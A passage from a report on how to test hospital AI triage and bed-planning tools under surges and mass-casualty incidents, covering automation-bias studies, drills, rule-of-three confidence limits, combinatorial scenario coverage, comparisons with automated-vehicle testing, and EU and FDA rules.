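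All of these are tests of routine care. To adapt the method to a surge, a tester would need to simulate staff numbers that change by the hour and doctors who ignore more alerts as they get busier. Doctors probably don't ignore alerts at random in an emergency, although that is a convenient assumption. A doctor with six patients waiting is likely to skip either the alerts that look least urgent, which is better than skipping at random, or all of them, which is worse.

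### When staff follow wrong advice

Acting on an alert helps only if the advice is right, so clinicians need to notice when it's wrong. Experimental results vary widely on how often they do.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were correct 73% of the time without AI and about 76% with advice from an ordinary model. With a deliberately biased model, which for example favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, accuracy fell to about 62%. Explaining the biased model's advice to clinicians did not significantly improve their accuracy.

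The effect was much larger in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), which asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. These gaps include both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so the harm alone may be smaller.

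Doctors did better in a simulated intensive-care unit. In *Evaluating the human safety net*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) gave 38 intensive-care doctors treatment recommendations, some unsafe. Most quickly rejected the unsafe ones, and many asked for senior help. But a few accepted unsafe advice after an experimenter playing the bedside nurse encouraged them to. Dangerous treatment is probably easier to recognise than a scan in the wrong category, which may explain much of the difference between the studies.

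Both safeguards are weaker at night and at weekends, when fewer senior doctors are on duty. Junior staff may be more likely to follow a bad recommendation and have nobody to ask about it. A mass-casualty incident adds time pressure, which Rosbach and colleagues (2024) studied in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. The experts abandoned correct first estimates after wrong AI advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it seemed to make their consequences worse. The experts worked on one image at a time, so the experiment did not reproduce the interruptions of a crowded department.

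These studies don't give a single figure for how often staff follow wrong recommendations that a tester could use in a simulator. Suppose a triage tool wrongly gives low priority to 4 of 20 severely injured patients. On average, 0.8 patients are affected if nurses follow 20% of the wrong recommendations, and 3.2 if they follow 80%. A tester should simulate both rates, then watch the hospital's own staff to find out which is closer to what they do.

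### What live exercises add

A live exercise can reveal shortages that the builders of a simulator did not think to include. Naru, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Mitigation Measures Captured by a Tertiary Hospital's Disaster Simulation*, observed one at a 900-bed Australian hospital in November 2023. More than 200 staff spent three hours responding to a simulated stadium grandstand collapse with 120 patients. Magnetic symbols represented the patients, and staff used them much like the casualty cards in the Swedish tests.

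All 20 operating theatres were in use. Ventilators ran out, so doctors and nurses had to squeeze air into patients' lungs by hand. Each missing ventilator therefore left one fewer clinician to treat other patients. A simulator that counts ventilators and clinicians separately would not account for this loss of staff.

The hospital also ran short of orderlies, who move patients around the building. An AI tool that correctly picks the next patient for a scan is little help if nobody can take that patient to the scanner. Staff sent patients for scans in batches to save trips, so they might have had good reason to ignore a tool that ranked patients one by one. They also repeatedly lost track of patients they had transferred or sent for scans, which would have made recommendations about those patients hard to follow.

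The resuscitation area kept free staff in reserve in case more critical casualties arrived, while growing numbers of patients with minor injuries waited elsewhere. Children's doctors treated adults with minor injuries. A simulator that assigns every free clinician to the next patient would represent both situations incorrectly.

Naru and colleagues aimed to describe problems and how staff adapted, not to measure performance. They had no exact figures for patient movements, so testers can learn from the study that a simulator should include orderlies, but not how many patients each orderly can move in an hour. The study also covers only one exercise.

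The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' surge test is smaller and easier to repeat. Staff know which one- or two-week period it will happen in, but not the day. It takes 75 minutes and needs four assessors, the hospital's command centre and two emergency staff who are free of other duties. Every 15 minutes, an assessor hands the emergency staff a list of new patients to find space for.

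In the default bombing scenario, the last list has 90 people, which works out to one every ten seconds. An AI tool that takes 30 seconds to open and read for each person would be useless at that rate unless it ranked the whole list at once.

### Switching a tool on during a drill

A hospital could add an AI tool to the American test without putting real patients at risk. Before the drill, the assessors would enter the invented patients into a test copy of the record system, along with any vital signs the tool needs. Two pairs of emergency staff would then work through the same lists in different rooms, one pair with the tool and the other without. The assessors would record how quickly each pair dealt with patients, and whether the pair with the tool opened it and followed it.

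The assessors could also plant a few wrong recommendations, which would be unethical with real patients. Each invented patient already has a correct urgency level that the players don't see, so the assessors could count the errors that staff accept. However, the descriptions are meant to make that level clear, so a test of reliance on AI needs harder cases, where bad advice is not so easy to spot.

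*Simulations for Augmented Reality Evaluation of Tools for Mass Casualty Incident Triage* (Nelson, Gabbard and colleagues, 2025) describes two simulations for rescuers that deliberately include such cases. They are designed to test augmented-reality headsets, which display information over the wearer's view. In the larger one, two rescuers have ten minutes to sort 20 actors at the scene of a fertiliser explosion. Nine play casualties who either need immediate care or are expected to die, two groups that are hard to tell apart. The headset records where rescuers look, what they select, how long they take and whether they choose the right category. The paper gives no results, but a hospital could record the same information in a drill.

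One drill would give only a rough estimate of how often staff follow bad advice. If they accepted 3 of 10 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and even that range assumes each decision is independent. Several hospitals would need to run the same test and pool their results. The testers could then use the pooled rate in a simulated surge.

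## How much does passing a set of scenarios prove?

If a tool passes every simulated scenario, that only puts an upper limit on how often it fails. The limit depends on the number of runs, the accuracy of the simulator and the share of the tool's working time that the scenarios represent. A faster computer can increase only the number of runs.

### What 1,000 clean runs show

A tool that fails in one run in 500 has a 14% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, so a clean record of that length can't rule out a failure rate that high. It does rule out much higher rates, since a tool that fails in one run in 100 would complete 1,000 runs without a failure only about once in 23,000 attempts.

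Testers usually report a 95% upper limit, calculated by a method that gives too low a limit in at most one test in 20. If the tool fails in a share p of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a tool completes n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate in such runs is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The limit is about 3% after 100 runs without a failure and about 0.3% after 1,000.

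Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a study has had. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 emergency patients who received a painkiller. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 patients to have them, so they added a comparison group. The same difficulty arises when testing hospital tools, since some patients wait too long for surgery with or without software. The rule of three suits failures that should almost never happen, such as ranking a bleeding patient last.

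*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment does no harm, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. A simulated run can show no harm just because the simulator doesn't track it. For example, a simulator that doesn't model the blood supply can't show that the tool's ranking delayed a transfusion.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 40 of the 1,000 runs include a severely injured child, the limit for those runs is about 7%, however good the overall figure is.

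When there are some failures, the limit is higher:

| Failures in 1,000 runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.47% |
| 4 | 0.91% |
| 5 | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.69% |

One of the pass rules for the January coach crash scenario allowed the tool to rank a severely injured patient too low in up to one run per 100. A tool that did this in 10 of 1,000 runs would pass, although its true rate in the simulator could be as high as 1.7%. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the tester could allow at most four failures in 1,000 runs.

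All these limits hold only if the runs are independent. Suppose 1,000 runs reuse the same 50 groups of casualties. If a failure depends on the casualties' details, the tester has in effect done only 50 tests, and the limit is close to 6%. Delos Reyes and colleagues report that each patient in the Boston experiment appeared an average of 9.4 times over 1,000 runs. More runs would better measure the effect of chance in the queue, but they wouldn't test the tool on kinds of patients missing from the test set.

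If a developer fixes two failures and repeats the same 1,000 runs, a clean result shows only that the fixes worked on those runs. The tester needs fresh runs to calculate a new limit.

### From single scenarios to a working year

A hospital will use the tool in many conditions, so it may want a single limit that covers them all. To calculate it, the tester divides the tool's working time into shifts, each as long as one simulated run, and groups similar shifts into classes. One class might be winter weekend nights with up to 20% more arrivals than usual.

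Let class i make up a share w_i of all shifts, and let r_i be the real failure rate in that class. Let w_0 be the share of shifts that belong to no tested class, with a failure rate of r_0. The overall failure rate R is the weighted average:

R = Σ w_i r_i + w_0 r_0

Nobody knows the real rates, but the tests put limits on them:

1. The runs show that the failure rate in the simulator is at most u_i for class i. With no failures, u_i comes from the rule of three.
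2. The real rate is higher than the simulated one by at most δ_i, the simulator's error for that class. The real rate is therefore at most u_i + δ_i.
3. The tests provide no information about the untested shifts, so the only safe assumption is that the tool could fail in all of them. This makes r_0 equal to 1.

Putting these together gives the limit:

R ≤ Σ w_i (u_i + δ_i) + w_0

All untested shifts are counted as failures because there are no simulation runs to justify a lower figure. This is pessimistic, as few tools would fail in every untested shift. A hospital could use a lower figure if it had other evidence, such as results from a similar hospital, but the simulation itself would not support that figure.

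The most important assumption is that the runs represent their class. The tester has to sample conditions roughly as often as they occur in practice. If all 1,000 runs of "Saturday nights in January" start with 97% of beds full and one senior doctor on duty, the limit applies only to nights like that, not to one with every bed full and no senior doctor.

Failures don't always become more common as conditions get worse, so testing only the hardest night in a class isn't enough. In one simulation described earlier, a large incident caused shorter waits for surgery than a small one. An automated search is a good way to find failures, but its runs don't represent a class either, because the program picks conditions that are likely to cause trouble. Its results therefore can't be used in the rule of three.

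The simulator's error, δ_i, is even harder to estimate. For a bombing there may be no real data to compare with the simulation, so δ_i is a judgement. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give an example of formal reasoning about how well simulated and real test results for automated vehicles agree. They call it a first step, so hospitals can't yet expect a standard method.

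The limit also applies only if the shares stay the same after the test and the hospital uses the version of the tool that was tested. An update that changes the tool's rankings would require new runs.

### Twelve classes and 12,000 clean runs

Suppose a tester divides a hospital's conditions into 12 classes that cover 98% of its shifts. The tool completes 1,000 runs in each class without a failure, and the simulator is perfect, so every δ_i is zero.

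The rule of three gives a limit of 0.3% for any one class. But if each of 12 independent limits has a 5% chance of being too low, there is a 46% chance that at least one is. To keep that chance below 5%, the tester can divide the 5% by 12 and allow each class a 0.42% chance of error. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a version of the formula for any confidence level. With a 0.42% chance of error, the 3 becomes about 5.5, and the limit for each class rises to 0.55%.

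The overall limit is therefore 0.98 × 0.55% + 2%, or about 2.5%. With three shifts a day, the hospital can rule out more than about 28 failed shifts a year. Up to 22 of those 28 are untested shifts.

The table shows what would lower this limit and what would raise it.

| Test | Total runs | From tested shifts | From untested shifts | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 classes covering 98%, 1,000 runs each | 12,000 | 0.54% | 2.00% | 2.54% |
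| The same with 10,000 runs each | 120,000 | 0.05% | 2.00% | 2.05% |
| One more class, raising coverage to 99.5% | 13,000 | 0.55% | 0.50% | 1.05% |
| The first test, with simulator error of up to 1 percentage point | 12,000 | 1.52% | 2.00% | 3.52% |

Running ten times as many simulations lowers the limit by about half a percentage point. Adding one class that covers most of the untested shifts lowers it by one and a half points and takes only 1,000 more runs. These figures overstate the risk from tested shifts, because all 12 classes are very unlikely to be at their upper limits at once. In a tighter calculation, untested shifts would account for an even larger part of the total.

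### Why an average over the year hides disasters

A tool could fail in every disaster and still stay under a very low limit on its overall failure rate. Suppose a hospital has one mass-casualty incident every nine years, and each lasts a day. Incidents make up 0.03% of its working time. A tool that failed throughout every incident but never on any other day would have an overall failure rate of 0.03%, far below the 2.5% in the example. Counting patients instead of time barely helps, because one incident adds so few patients to nine years of records.

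A hospital that wants to know whether a tool will work in a disaster should therefore ask for a separate result for each disaster scenario. The limit for one class is u_i + δ_i. It doesn't depend on the shares, so nobody has to estimate how often a coach crashes or a bomb goes off. It still depends on the simulator's error, which is likely to be largest in disaster scenarios.

Developers of automated vehicles use two kinds of claim. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes statistics on a vehicle's overall performance from criteria for the risk in particular scenarios. These criteria cover both known and unknown scenarios, in line with the safety standard ISO 21448. A hospital can likewise use the overall figure to decide whether to use a bed-planning tool from day to day, while the results from disaster scenarios belong in its emergency plan.

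### How much of the range did the Boston experiment test?

The share of working time is one measure of scenario coverage. Another is to list the conditions that could vary and count how many combinations the tester tried.

Delos Reyes and colleagues varied three conditions in their simulated surges: arrivals, clinicians and the time laboratory tests took. Each condition had a normal level and four worse ones, giving 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible combinations. The researchers tested 13 of these, made up of normal conditions and 12 scenarios that each changed one condition.

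| What the tester counts | Possible | Tested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single levels, such as 20% more arrivals | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| Pairs of levels, such as 20% more arrivals with 10% fewer clinicians | 75 | 27 | 36% |
| Complete combinations of all three | 125 | 13 | 10% |

The 75 pairs come from three ways of choosing two conditions, each with 25 combinations of levels. Because at least one condition in every pair was normal, the experiment covered only nine of each 25 combinations: one with both conditions normal, four with only the first changed and four with only the second changed. It did not include the other 16, in which both conditions are worse than normal.

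Running the same 13 scenarios a million times each would leave these counts unchanged. The study's 13,000 runs could instead have covered all 125 combinations, with 104 runs each. If each run had a pass mark, a combination with no failures would then have an upper limit of just under 3% on its failure rate, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 runs. Which is better depends on what the tester already knows. Queues grow much faster when two things go wrong together, so a rough answer for all 125 combinations would probably be more useful to a hospital than a precise one for 13.

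*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) uses the term "combinatorial coverage" for the share of valid combinations of a given number of factors that appear in a test set. This measure leaves out impossible combinations, such as a surgeon who is both absent and operating. Testers first have to divide factors that vary continuously, like the number of arrivals, into levels.

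Coverage depends on which conditions and levels are listed. If the Boston researchers had listed double the usual number of arrivals as a sixth level but not tested it, there would have been 150 combinations and their coverage would have fallen from 10% to 9%. If they had instead added two conditions with two levels each, such as injury type (ordinary or blast) and patient names (complete or missing), there would have been 500 combinations and their coverage would have been 2.6%. A developer could reach 100% just by listing a narrow range, so readers need to see the list behind a coverage figure.

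Most days in most hospitals fall into a few ordinary combinations of conditions, so 13 scenarios could cover nearly all of a year while missing nine in ten combinations. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) treats the range of conditions as a space with a volume, and divides the volume in which the system passed by the total. Rare conditions then count as much as common ones. This suits disaster testing, but the result doesn't show how often the tool will fail in an ordinary year.

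### Testing every pair

Three conditions with five levels each make 125 combinations, which are few enough to test in full. The January coach crash has 11 settings a tester might vary, from the arrivals to the quality of the data, and five levels for each would make about 49 million combinations. Pairwise testing keeps the number of scenarios manageable by requiring only that every pair of levels from two different settings appear together in at least one scenario.

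The method relies on each scenario covering many pairs at once. For the three conditions in Boston, 25 scenarios are enough. Each cell in this table is one scenario and shows the delay to laboratory tests in minutes.

| | Usual clinicians | 5% fewer | 10% fewer | 15% fewer | 20% fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual arrivals | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 5% more | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| 10% more | 10 | 15 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
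| 15% more | 15 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 20% more | 20 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Every delay appears exactly once in each row and column, so the 25 scenarios include all 75 pairs. With 13,000 runs, each scenario would get 520, and the upper limit on the failure rate for a scenario with no failures would be about 0.6%.

This plan still leaves out 100 of the 125 combinations, including the worst one. The bottom right corner of the table combines 20% more arrivals with 20% fewer clinicians, but the laboratory delay there is only 15 minutes. A tester should rearrange the table to include the worst case, but any arrangement of 25 combinations will still leave out 100.

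The case for pairwise testing comes from studies of ordinary software. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compared how many conditions had to coincide before various programs failed. One of its sources was 15 years of American medical device recalls. Of 342 recalls of devices with software, 109 had enough detail to determine how many conditions were involved. Testing every pair of conditions could have found 97% of those flaws, and the most complicated needed four conditions at once. Failures in web browser and server software needed up to six.

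Kuhn and colleagues also cite a weaker result from NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, where testing all pairs found over 80% of some kinds of error in the planning software but only about half of the errors in its engine and interfaces. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the American standards agency NIST, therefore recommends testing all combinations of four to six conditions for very strong assurance. NIST calls this "effectively exhaustive" but states that such testing can't guarantee finding every defect.

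The number of scenarios needed rises steeply with the number of conditions in each combination. With five levels per condition, covering all pairs takes at least 25 scenarios, and covering all groups of four takes at least 625. Kuhn and colleagues suggest multiplying such estimates by two or three in practice. For the coach crash, that means about 50 to 75 scenarios for pairs and 1,250 to 1,875 for groups of four. At 1,000 runs per scenario, covering groups of four could take nearly two million runs. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) notes that testers usually add other methods, such as random testing, to catch faults that appear only when more conditions combine than the plan covers.

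There is good reason to doubt that the figures from medical devices apply to hospital AI. A recalled device typically contains a programming error that appears whenever certain settings coincide. A prediction model can be wrong about some patients under any settings, so testers need to know how many. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) tried the method on software that recognises objects in images. Test sets that covered all combinations of two, three or four parameters never reproduced the developer's quality figures, probably because they included rare combinations far more often than real images do. A pass rate from a pairwise test is therefore not an estimate of how often the tool will be right in use.

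Kuhn and colleagues also caution that the approach may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events. In a surge, 30 casualties arriving before the off-duty doctors are a different test from 30 arriving after them. Testers can make the order one of the conditions they vary, for example by having staff arrive early, on time or late, but they will still miss orders that nobody thought to list.

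Pairwise testing is a sensible minimum for a hospital simulator because it would show what happens when a surge coincides with a staff shortage. It would not justify calling the tool safe in every combination of conditions.

### What automated driving can teach hospitals

Developers of automated vehicles have faced these problems for longer. The rule of three shows why they can't rely on road tests to prove that their cars are safe. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles such tests would require. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the death rate) without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

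Assuming a perfect record is also optimistic. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the same fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take 518 years, to show that cars with a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers are safer. They concluded that developers need other methods, including simulation and scenario tests, and that some uncertainty will remain even then.

To be 95% confident that a tool fails in fewer than 5% of mass-casualty incidents, a hospital would need to use it in 59 incidents without a failure. At one incident every nine years, that would take about 530 years. Waiting for real incidents is therefore impractical, which is the best argument for simulating them.

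The miles also have to cover the right conditions. In a mailing-list discussion of these results, an engineer said that about a million miles would be enough to compare crashes of all kinds. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this holds only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers. Likewise, a hospital AI tool's performance over 1,000 quiet shifts is not evidence of how it would perform after a bombing.

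*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao et al., 2020) reaches a conclusion similar to Kalra and Paddock's and recommends combining road tests with evidence from a system's design and verification. By then Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and over 10 billion in simulation. Zhao and colleagues add that scenario tests are more informative than road miles only under some conditions, so a hospital shouldn't treat simulation as fully replacing ordinary use.

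The most useful idea to borrow is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive itself, such as dry city streets in daylight. *SCOUT* (2025) defines scenario coverage as how far a dataset includes the conditions, behaviours and hazards possible within this domain. A hospital could likewise limit a triage tool to incidents with up to 45 casualties, at least one senior doctor on duty and a working record system. Staff can rely on a thoroughly tested tool with a narrow domain because they can see when the hospital has gone beyond that domain.

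The comparison with driving fails in several ways. One is that vehicle developers have a much better list of what goes wrong. *The missing link* (2021) cites an American catalogue of pre-crash situations that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. It suggests using the remaining 0.6% as a basis for estimating the risk that the tests don't cover, which plays the same role as w_0. Using the catalogue this way assumes that automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers. Hospitals don't have a comparable catalogue for mass-casualty incidents.

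Failures are also easier to see on the road than in a hospital. A collision is obvious, and the death rate from human driving provides a benchmark. If a patient dies in a disaster after a tool ranked them too low, nobody may be able to tell whether a better ranking would have saved them, and nobody knows how often nurses make the same mistake. This is another reason to run each scenario with and without the tool.

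Evidence is also harder to pool across hospitals than across cars. A car maker can add up the miles driven by thousands of identical cars on similar roads, but two hospitals with identical software may have different staff, layouts and patients, so a result with no failures at one is weaker evidence about the other.

Finally, an emergency department has to keep treating patients when an AI tool leaves its domain, whereas an automated car may be able to stop at the roadside. Staff can put a decision-support tool aside and rank patients themselves, but they would have to switch at the busiest moment. An AI agent that had been assigning beds all evening would be harder to replace.

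### Do unforeseen events make coverage meaningless?

The most harmful disasters are often ones that nobody expected. A sceptic might say that a coverage figure is worthless because the list of scenarios leaves these out, and no one can know how much is missing. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) supports this view. It argues that engineers can't describe every situation a vehicle will have to handle. In an ordinary car, the driver deals with the unknown situations.

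A failed test is useful even when it covers few of the possible scenarios. The Boston experiment tried only 13 of 125 combinations, all of them mild, and still showed that the models missed more long-staying patients when the department was crowded. A hospital can act on that result without knowing how many other problems the experiment missed.

A hospital can also estimate the untested share without listing possible causes. It can count the past days on which arrivals, staffing, occupancy and laboratory times were all within the tested range, and treat every other day as untested. If 3,200 of 3,287 days were within the range, the untested share was about 2.6%. A day on which an unforeseen event tripled arrivals would count as untested.

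This method has a serious gap, because an unforeseen event can leave all the recorded conditions looking normal. In the first weeks of Covid-19, for example, sepsis alerts rose sharply in American hospitals that were emptier than usual. A count based on how full the hospitals were would have classed those weeks as easy. The estimate also assumes that the next nine years will resemble the last nine. The real untested share may be larger than estimated, so an overall limit such as 2.5% is not a guarantee.

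The objection is much weaker against claims about single scenarios. A result for a coach crash with 45 casualties still holds if a new disease appears next year, though it doesn't apply to the disease. Marking the tested range lets staff see whether the tool they are relying on has passed a relevant test.

Some risk will remain after any amount of testing. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) assumes that vehicles in open traffic will have incidents, and concludes that their developers need a defensible case that the remaining risk is acceptable. Such a case for a hospital tool would have to list the scenarios tested and those left out.

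### Two ways to report the same result

Suppose the triage tool completes 1,000 independent runs of the January coach crash, and in none of them does it rank a severely injured patient below a slightly injured one for more than 10 minutes. A developer might write:

> Simulation testing shows that our tool is safe in mass-casualty incidents, with a failure rate below 0.3%.

A sound report of the same result would be longer:

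> In 1,000 simulated runs of a coach crash with 45 casualties on a Saturday night in January, version 2.1 never ranked a severely injured patient below a slightly injured one for more than 10 minutes. The failure rate on this measure in this simulated scenario is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. We have not compared the simulator with a real incident. We did not test explosions, more than 45 casualties or a complete failure of the record system.

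Both statements use the correct figure of 0.3%, but the first presents it as a measure of the tool's overall safety in all real mass-casualty incidents. The figure is the rate of one kind of ranking error in one simulated coach crash. The test had two other pass rules, on waits for surgery and on patients who were not in the crash. The report should give those results too, because the tool could have failed both rules and the 0.3% would still be correct.

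A report should also separate missed patients from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the example of a vehicle's safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only the total of four errors, a reader couldn't tell whether the monitor had missed four dangers or none. They found that claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic, even when assessors try to be cautious.

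A purchasing committee may want something shorter than the full report. A summary page could include the line "Passed on ranking errors in a simulated 45-casualty coach crash; not tested on explosions." From that line, a nurse in charge on the night of an explosion would know that the tool had not passed a test for that kind of event.

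## What do the rules require, and what should follow a simulation?

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test emergency triage tools before selling them, but it doesn't mention surges or staff shortages. American hospitals must rehearse emergencies at least twice a year, under rules that don't mention AI tools. A developer and a hospital could therefore both follow the letter of these rules without anyone testing the tool in a simulated disaster.

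### Which tools the EU treats as high-risk

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes emergency patient triage in point 5(d). The wording is awkward, and a lawyer could read it as covering only the dispatch of triage systems. The examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) support a wider reading:

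| Tool | Status in the draft | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks emergency patients without making a clinical assessment | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Triage tool that is a medical device and needs an official conformity check | High-risk under Annex I, which covers regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Shows where casualties are and their body temperature, without ranking them | On the list but exempt | Developer must register it and document why it is exempt |
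| Estimates healing time for bed management | Outside point 5(d) | None under this point |

Most triage tools probably belong in the second row, because it is hard to rank patients by symptoms and vital signs without making a clinical assessment. The Boston length-of-stay model and the North Carolina bed-request software are closest to the last row. The high-risk duties may therefore not apply to them, although a bad bed forecast can also delay care for very sick patients.

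A tool stays on the high-risk list even if a nurse makes the final decision, because the European Commission looks only at the tool's intended purpose. The triage tool in the January coach crash example would therefore still be high-risk. The Commission also treats linked parts of an AI agent as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

The high-risk duties for Annex III tools were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them by 16 months, and those for medical devices by 12 months, partly because technical standards were late. Tools already in use by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a private hospital could keep using an unchanged tool from 2027 indefinitely. Tools intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

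### What the EU testing duty covers

The European Commission's *Article 9* contains the current wording of the testing duty. Developers must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using a tool as intended. They must also test it before it goes on the market, using measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance. The coach crash rule that allowed a serious ranking error in at most one run per 100 is one such threshold. Testing in real conditions is optional.

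A regulator could argue that this duty already covers surges, because winter demand rises every year and is therefore a foreseeable risk for any emergency tool, and because hospitals have to plan for mass-casualty incidents. A developer might reply that it doesn't control hospital staffing, and that Article 9 covers only risks that a developer can reduce through the tool's design or the information it provides. But the developer can still find out the minimum number of nurses needed for the tool to help, and tell the hospital.

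Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults in their surroundings. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the accuracy the developer found in testing and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Crowding is one such circumstance, because recall fell in the Boston experiment when the department filled up.

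Technical standards could settle the question. The law presumes that a developer who follows an official standard meets the requirements it covers. In May 2026, three draft standards were open for public comment and most of the others were still in preparation, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). A standard that listed surge and staffing scenarios would probably change developers' behaviour more than a legal argument about the word "foreseeable".

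The AI Act's testing and robustness duties could also become narrower for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where medical-device law and other product laws already give equal protection. It may limit the duties there, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall.

A hospital can take on the developer's duties. Data Protection Report gives the example of an organisation that builds an agent for a high-risk purpose from a general-purpose model. A hospital that built its own triage agent this way would be responsible for testing it. Under the 2026 amendments, the model's original developer must tell the hospital about known limitations and give it access for testing, unless the developer has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

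### Which tools the FDA regulates

US law exempts some decision-support software from medical-device regulation. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration interprets the exemption. Broadly, exempt software does not analyse medical images or signals, works from ordinary medical information, supports a health professional's decision without dictating it, and lets the professional check the reasons for its advice.

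The last condition is the hardest to meet in an emergency. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA doubts whether anyone can check the reasons for advice on a time-critical decision. A tool meant for sorting casualties would therefore probably be a medical device. But the FDA has not defined "time-critical", and the test depends on the software's intended use. A tool sold for unhurried use on the wards could be exempt, even if doctors had only seconds to read its advice during a mass-casualty event.

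This guidance covers which tools the FDA regulates and sets no test scenarios. A separate 2023 FDA guidance covers computer models that developers submit as evidence for a medical device. The developer states the question the model will help answer, how much the answer will depend on the model, and how serious a wrong decision would be. The more a decision depends on the model and the worse the possible harm, the stronger the evidence for the model needs to be.

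The FDA wrote that guidance for models based on physics or known mechanisms, such as how an implant heats up in a scanner, and excluded stand-alone machine learning. The guidance does not obviously cover simulated hospitals, but its reasoning is useful for them. A simulator that provides the only evidence that a tool works after an explosion needs much better checks than a simulator that supplements a trial on real patients.

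### Emergency exercises

American hospitals that treat Medicare or Medicaid patients, which is nearly all of them, must test their emergency plans at least twice a year. One test must be a full-scale community exercise, or an exercise of the hospital's own response if no community exercise is available. The other can be a tabletop discussion. A real emergency that activates the plan can replace the next full-scale exercise. The plan must also include strategies for emergency staffing, which is one of the conditions missing from the AI rules.

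The Coalition Surge Test simulates the evacuation of at least 20% of the acute-care beds in a coalition, a group of local hospitals and emergency services that plan together. In a coalition with 2,000 such beds, staff would have to find places and transport for at least 400 patients, though no patients actually move. ASPR, which designed the test, has since introduced a successor called the Medical Response and Surge Exercise.

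An evacuation would be a hard test for the North Carolina bed-request software, which counts only patients in the emergency department. Patients transferred from an evacuated hospital might go straight to a ward, so the software would not count them even though they took the beds it was requesting.

Neither kind of exercise requires hospitals to include their AI tools, though hospitals could add them.

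### A silent trial

A tool that passes its simulations still has to work with the hospital's own computers and patients. In a silent trial, the tool receives live data and makes predictions, but staff don't see them. Researchers compare the predictions with what happens to the patients. The trial can reveal problems that a simulator's builders didn't know about, such as a laboratory system that sends results under a different name at night.

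A silent trial measures performance under ordinary conditions well. A department with 130 patients a day would see about 11,700 in three months, and about 8,800 of them would stay over four hours if the proportion were the same as in Boston. That is enough to measure a recall of 91% to within about 0.6 percentage points. If the simulator had predicted 91% and the trial measured 80%, the hospital would have good reason to doubt the results from simulated surges too.

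The trial is very unlikely to include a disaster. The table assumes one mass-casualty incident every nine years, with every date equally likely.

| Condition | Chance that a three-month silent trial includes it |
|---|---|
| A weekend | Certain |
| A winter surge | High from December to February, low from April to June |
| A mass-casualty incident | 3% |
| A mass-casualty incident on a winter weekend | 0.8% if the trial covers the whole winter, otherwise less |

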